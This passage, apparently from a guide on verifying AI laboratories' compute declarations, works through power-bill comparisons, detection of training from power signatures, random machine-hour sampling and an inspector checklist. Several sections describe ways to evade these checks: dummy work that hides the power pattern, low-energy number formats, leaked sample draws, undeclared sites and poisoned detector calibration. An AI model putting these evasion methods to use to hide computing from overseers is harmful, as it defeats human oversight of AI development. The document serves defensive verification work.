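To compare the bill with the declaration, the inspector needs to know how much power a chip draws when working and when idle. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) report in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* that a server with eight H100s drew about 7.7 kilowatts on average in heavy training and 1.8 kilowatts when idle. That is 0.96 kilowatts per working chip and a little under a quarter of that per idle chip.

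Network equipment, storage and cooling add to this. Engineers at Meta calculated that a 150-megawatt site could hold 108,000 H100s, or 1.39 kilowatts each, according to Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*. The example therefore uses 1.4 kilowatts for a working chip's share of the whole site and a quarter of that, 0.35 kilowatts, for an idle one:

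- In use: 13.14 million chip-hours × 1.4 kilowatts = 18.4 GWh
- Idle: 8.76 million chip-hours × 0.35 kilowatts = 3.1 GWh
- Total: 21.5 GWh

The bill is 6.9 GWh higher. A chip uses 1.05 kWh more in an hour of work than in an hour idle, so the gap corresponds to about 6.6 million extra chip-hours of use. The chips would then have been in use 90% of the time.

An H100 can do about 368 trillion operations a second in training, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026). At that speed, 6.6 million chip-hours comes to about 8.7 × 10²⁴ operations. For comparison, an American order that is no longer in force required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over ten times that number.

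The figure for operations is less certain than the figure for chip-hours because training speed varies widely. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a real training run on Nvidia's newer B300 chips reached 21% of their rated speed, or about 470 trillion operations a second. The Megatron Core paper reports 1,233 trillion on the closely related GB300. Differences in the model, the software and the number format can all contribute to such a gap, so an inspector should report the number of operations as a range.

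The 1.4 kilowatts matters even more, because a modest error in it changes what the bill means:

| Working chip's share of site power | Expected at 60% use | All chips working nonstop | What a bill of 28.4 GWh would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 kilowatts | 18.4 GWh | 26.3 GWh | More equipment than the laboratory declared |
| 1.4 kilowatts | 21.5 GWh | 30.7 GWh | 90% use |
| 1.6 kilowatts | 24.5 GWh | 35.0 GWh | 75% use |

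The inspector can narrow this down on site by having the laboratory run a known job on a few hundred servers while the power company reads its own meter.

The idle figure needs the same care. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, measured 72.5 watts for an idle H100 and 696 watts at its peak, so an idle chip draws about a tenth of its peak power. The rest of the server keeps running, so the server's total power falls by a smaller proportion. An inspector who applied the one-tenth figure to the whole site would expect only 19.6 GWh and would find a 1.9 GWh discrepancy even if the laboratory were honest.

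### What could fill the gap

The inspector should record the 6.9 GWh as a finding before asking the laboratory about it. The laboratory may have an innocent explanation, but it has to account for that much energy.

| Explanation | What it would take to fill the gap | Next question |
|---|---|---|
| The billing period is longer than the quarter | About 29 extra days | Which dates do the power company's readings cover? |
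| Hot weather | Cooling at more than three times its usual level | Does the load fall on cool nights? |
| Other equipment on the same supply | 3.2 megawatts, day and night | Where do the cables go? |
| Idle chips with programs still loaded | "Idle" chips drawing about 80% of full power | What does such a chip draw when the inspector measures it? |
| Dummy work that keeps the power steady | The same | How far does the load fall when the laboratory switches it off? |
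| Undeclared chips in the building | About 2,250, working nonstop | How many chips does the inspector count? |
| Undeclared work on declared chips | 6.6 million chip-hours | What was a randomly chosen machine doing at a randomly chosen time? |

The last two would be false declarations. The others are real features of data centers, though some look too small here. Meta planned to use about a tenth of its power for cooling and other mechanical systems. It found that hot weather could briefly push them above the plan, but that is much less than a tripling that lasts a whole quarter.

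Chips with loaded but inactive programs also seem to use too little power to account for the unexplained electricity, which is 24% of the bill in the example. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that such a chip draws more power than one might expect, but training jobs on a university's AI cluster spent only 6% of their energy in this state.

Dummy work is a stronger candidate. When thousands of chips train a model together, they pause at the same moments, and the resulting swings in power can damage equipment or disturb the grid. Ardestani and colleagues describe software that fills the pauses with meaningless calculations. Running it can draw nearly 800 watts on a GB200, a newer chip than the H100.

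However, dummy work runs on the chips, so it should have raised the internal meter's reading as well as the bill. The laboratory would have to explain why the reading did not rise. Cooling and office equipment do not pose this problem, because the internal meter does not measure their electricity use.

Meta also found that the meters built into its server racks read too high. That error cannot explain the laboratory's mismatch either, because the laboratory's internal reading is too low to match the bill.

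If the answers don't explain the gap, the inspector can ask for a meter that takes more frequent readings of the site's power supply. Training on many chips usually alternates between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the power draw rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter taking at least two readings a second detected at least 96% of training runs within five minutes, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

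The best disguise tested escaped detection in 13% of day-long runs, but training an equally good model with it took at least nearly twice as much computing. The test used no data from a real site, and other equipment with a similar rhythm in its power use would also set off the alarm. Meta used dummy work to remove the rhythm from its cluster's power use, so the laboratory should switch off any such software during the measurement.

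### Why a matching bill would not clear the laboratory

Even if the bill had shown the expected 21.5 GWh, the laboratory could have hidden work, because the same number of operations can use very different amounts of electricity.

In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) measured the energy used per operation on the A100, an older Nvidia chip. A calculation in one number format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mostly on the numbers being multiplied. Multiplying zeros uses less energy because fewer transistors switch. A laboratory could declare a job with numbers that take more energy to multiply, run it with numbers that take less, and use the saved electricity for something else.

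In the test, a dishonest run used the same energy as an honest one while hiding work equal to 41% of what the chip could have done in that time. The calculated worst case was 116%, which can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a simpler number format that runs faster. That figure is pessimistic for the inspector, since it assumes that the hidden work uses as little energy as multiplying zeros, which achieves nothing. With several further checks and assumptions, including a rerun of the declared work, the limit on hidden work fell to about 6%. But the rerun helps only if the inspector knows the speed setting of the laboratory's chips, and nobody can yet verify that from outside.

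An electricity bill can also understate a site's use. Baker and colleagues warn of hidden power cables and unmetered generators, and suggest comparing the billed electricity with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

The laboratory could also exaggerate how long its permitted jobs took. Suppose it declares 6 million chip-hours for a job that needs 4 × 10²⁴ operations. If each chip does 368 trillion operations a second, the job should take about 3 million chip-hours. The other 3 million could be hidden work, and the bill would look right because the chips were busy. Slow software could be an innocent explanation, so the inspector should rerun part of the job with the laboratory's own code and time it.

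### Drawing machine-hours at random

The inspector now knows that something is probably wrong, but not which machines to look at. To find out, the inspector could pick machines and times at random and check what each machine was doing. With eight chips per machine, the site has 1,250 machines and about 2.7 million machine-hours in the quarter.

1. Walk through the building and list every machine by serial number.
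2. Take the laboratory's final job log, including the hours it calls idle.
3. Only then draw a random machine and a random hour, and repeat.
4. Compare the laboratory's account of each draw with evidence it could not have changed since, and rerun part of the work.

Sampling machine-hours from the building, rather than jobs from the laboratory's list, covers the hours that the laboratory calls idle, where it would probably put hidden work.

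Inspectors must arrange the evidence for step 4 before the quarter begins. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint, a short code that changes if the data changes, of all data entering and leaving a data center. The laboratory can keep the data secret, but it must later show that its declared work matches the fingerprints. For an hour declared idle, a power sensor on the machine may be enough.

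In the example, 30% of the machine-hours are misdeclared. If each check is reliable, one draw misses the false hours 70% of the time, and ten draws all miss them 0.7¹⁰ of the time, or about 3%. Smaller violations need many more draws:

| Misdeclared share | Chance that ten draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 9 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

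The number of draws hardly depends on the size of the site, so 299 draws would also be enough for a laboratory with 100,000 chips. It does depend on how reliably each check recognizes a false hour. If a check does so only half the time, ten draws miss a 30% violation about 20% of the time, and detecting a 1% violation takes 598 draws instead of 299.

The inspector also has to spread the draws over time. If the laboratory used all its machines for hidden work 30% of the time, an inspector who checked 300 machines in a single hour would have a 70% chance of finding nothing, and checking more machines in that hour would not change this.

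### Two ways to defeat the sample

If the laboratory learns the ten draws before it hands over its log, it can record those ten machine-hours truthfully and lie about the rest. The chance of missing the violation then rises from 3% to 100%. Drawing 299 machine-hours would not help, because the laboratory could record them all truthfully and still lie about the other 99.99% or so. If the laboratory learns only five of the ten draws, the chance of missing the violation is 17%. A leak of this kind defeated the auditors' sample at Equity Funding.

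The laboratory can also move the work to another site, where 3,000 undeclared chips running all quarter would supply the same 6.6 million chip-hours. The bill for the declared site would then come to 21.5 GWh, and every draw would pass. Because none of the hidden machines is on the inspector's list, the chance of finding them this way is zero, however many draws the inspector makes.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) expects inspectors to know about the large sites but says that violators might keep small secret ones. It suggests that checking the monitored sites remains worthwhile because violators would still want to use them, as they hold most of the computing power. To find the 3,000 chips, the inspector has to start from the chip makers' sales records.

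### The checklist

A check can also stop working without anyone noticing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current during permitted work. The system raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. In a day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, usually within about three seconds.

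When the recordings left out a kind of permitted work, the system usually raised constant false alarms, which an inspector would have noticed. But when Kimpson slipped some training, about 5% of the total, into the recordings used to set the alarm level, the system missed training hidden beside permitted work and raised no false alarms. It still caught undisguised training, so it would have appeared to work in an easy test.

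Inspectors can guard against this by testing themselves. With the laboratory's consent, one inspector could run a disguised job on a few machines without telling the colleagues who do the checking. If they miss it, their clean results for the rest of the site are weak evidence that nothing is hidden there.

| Step | Fraud that taught it | Signs that the step has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List who can change each record. | ZZZZ Best | Every record leads back to the laboratory or to people it pays. |
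| 2. List the machines yourself. | Equity Funding | The laboratory supplied the list, or serial numbers are missing or repeated. |
| 3. Send your questions to outsiders yourself. | Parmalat | The laboratory supplied the address or handed over the reply. |
| 4. Write down each mismatch before anyone explains it. | Satyam | The mismatch has disappeared from the file, and only the laboratory has confirmed the explanation. |
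| 5. Draw the sample after the laboratory has handed over its records. | Equity Funding | The laboratory asks for time before it shows you the items you chose. |
| 6. Ask for a result that paper cannot supply, such as a rerun on machines you choose. | Wirecard | The laboratory offers a demonstration of its own instead, or the test keeps slipping. |
| 7. Ask suppliers what else they sold to the laboratory, and where it went. | Parmalat | All your questions came from the declaration. |
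| 8. Report every refusal as a failed check. | Wirecard | The summary reports no evidence of a violation when the laboratory withheld the evidence. |
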